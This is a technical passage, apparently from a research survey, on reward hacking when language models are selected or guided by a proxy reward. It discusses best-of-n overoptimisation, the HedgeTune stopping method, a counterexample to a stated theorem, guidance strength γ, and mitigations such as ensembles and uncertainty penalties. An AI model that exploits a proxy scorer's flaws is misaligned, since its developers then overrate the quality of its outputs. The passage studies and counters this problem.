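The clearest results for language models concern best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n strengthens the selection and makes it more likely that the proxy reward overestimates the quality of the chosen answer.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) first tested this with an artificial error. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. They then made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the true reward rose and then fell.

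A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. An established reward model supplied the true reward, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies. With some proxies, the true reward showed the same rise and fall. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, it was best not to select among responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. There the true reward is whether the answer is correct, so an imperfect measure of the true reward can't explain the fall.

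Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose the stopping point. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, which it uses to estimate how the average true reward changes with the strength of selection and to find the strength at which the change is zero. They also used a softer form of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random but favours high scores by an adjustable amount. The tuned soft version gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50, even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses.

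HedgeTune's main limitation is that it requires true scores, which developers use a proxy to avoid obtaining. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger but more expensive judge.

They also present a theorem that the true reward either changes in one direction or has a single turning point as selection gets stronger. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. For example, suppose responses are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 63% at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, which is a reasonable assumption for a scorer that is reliable except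 at its highest scores.

### From selection strength to γ

Khalaf and colleagues don't discuss guidance, but their corrected result extends to an ideal version of it that acts on whole texts. This version multiplies the probability of each text x by q(x)^γ, where q(x) is the implied probability that x has the commanded label. The factor equals exp(γ log q(x)), so it has the same exponential form as one of the families in the theorem, with γ as the selection strength and log q as the score. If the average true reward of texts with a given q rises and then falls once as q increases, the average true reward under guidance can have at most one peak as γ grows.

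The decoding-time realignment of Liu and colleagues is the closest match, with a larger γ equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. If the aligned model was trained on a flawed proxy reward, increasing γ also strengthens selection for outputs that exploit the flaws.

For a model with reward tokens, there are several differences:

- With exact branches and a deterministic scorer, γ has no effect, so only the command affects hacking.
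- With noisy labels and a middle command, a larger γ draws outputs towards the commanded level, so the true reward need not fall.
- Token-by-token guidance only approximates the reweighting of whole texts, so a second peak is possible.
- Best-of-n returns a text that the model wrote without guidance. Guidance changes the writing itself, and the true reward can fall because the text becomes incoherent.

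None of the studies described here plots proxy reward and true reward against γ for a language model with reward tokens. The closest result is from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, where raising γ beyond 2 kept increasing the implicit reward while the explicit reward roughly levelled off. That pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but the explicit reward is also only a proxy for the true reward.

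A developer could look for the turning point much as HedgeTune does. The covariance rule from *PrefPI* implies that, in the ideal case, the true reward rises with γ as long as its covariance with log q is positive. The developer would generate texts at the current γ, ask people to grade them, and compare the grades with the log-ratio between the branches. If texts with higher ratios get better grades, γ can go up, but if they get worse grades, it is already too high. In the quality-and-length example, the covariance reaches zero at γ ≈ 2.2, where the true reward peaks.

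### Improving the labels

A lower γ limits how far the outputs move but doesn't correct the scorer's errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) makes the same point about the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Combining several reward models reduced hacking in the paper's experiments but didn't eliminate it, which is unsurprising if the models share some errors.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines reward models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power, and reports that calibrating the powers reduces hacking on maths and on questions about images. The guidance formula similarly multiplies the unconditioned probability, raised to the power 1 − γ, by the conditioned probability, raised to the power γ. Tuning γ against a trusted measure is therefore a simple case of this calibration.

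To reduce reward hacking, *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score before choosing the best response. Unfamiliar responses therefore need a higher score to be chosen. Developers of a reward-conditioned model could apply the same penalty once, before sorting the training texts into bins. An unusual text with an unreliable high score would then be less likely to enter the top bin, and its peculiarities would contribute less to the difference that γ multiplies. This would require relabelling the data and retraining the model, and it wouldn't correct errors where the estimated uncertainty is low, such as a consistent bias toward long answers.
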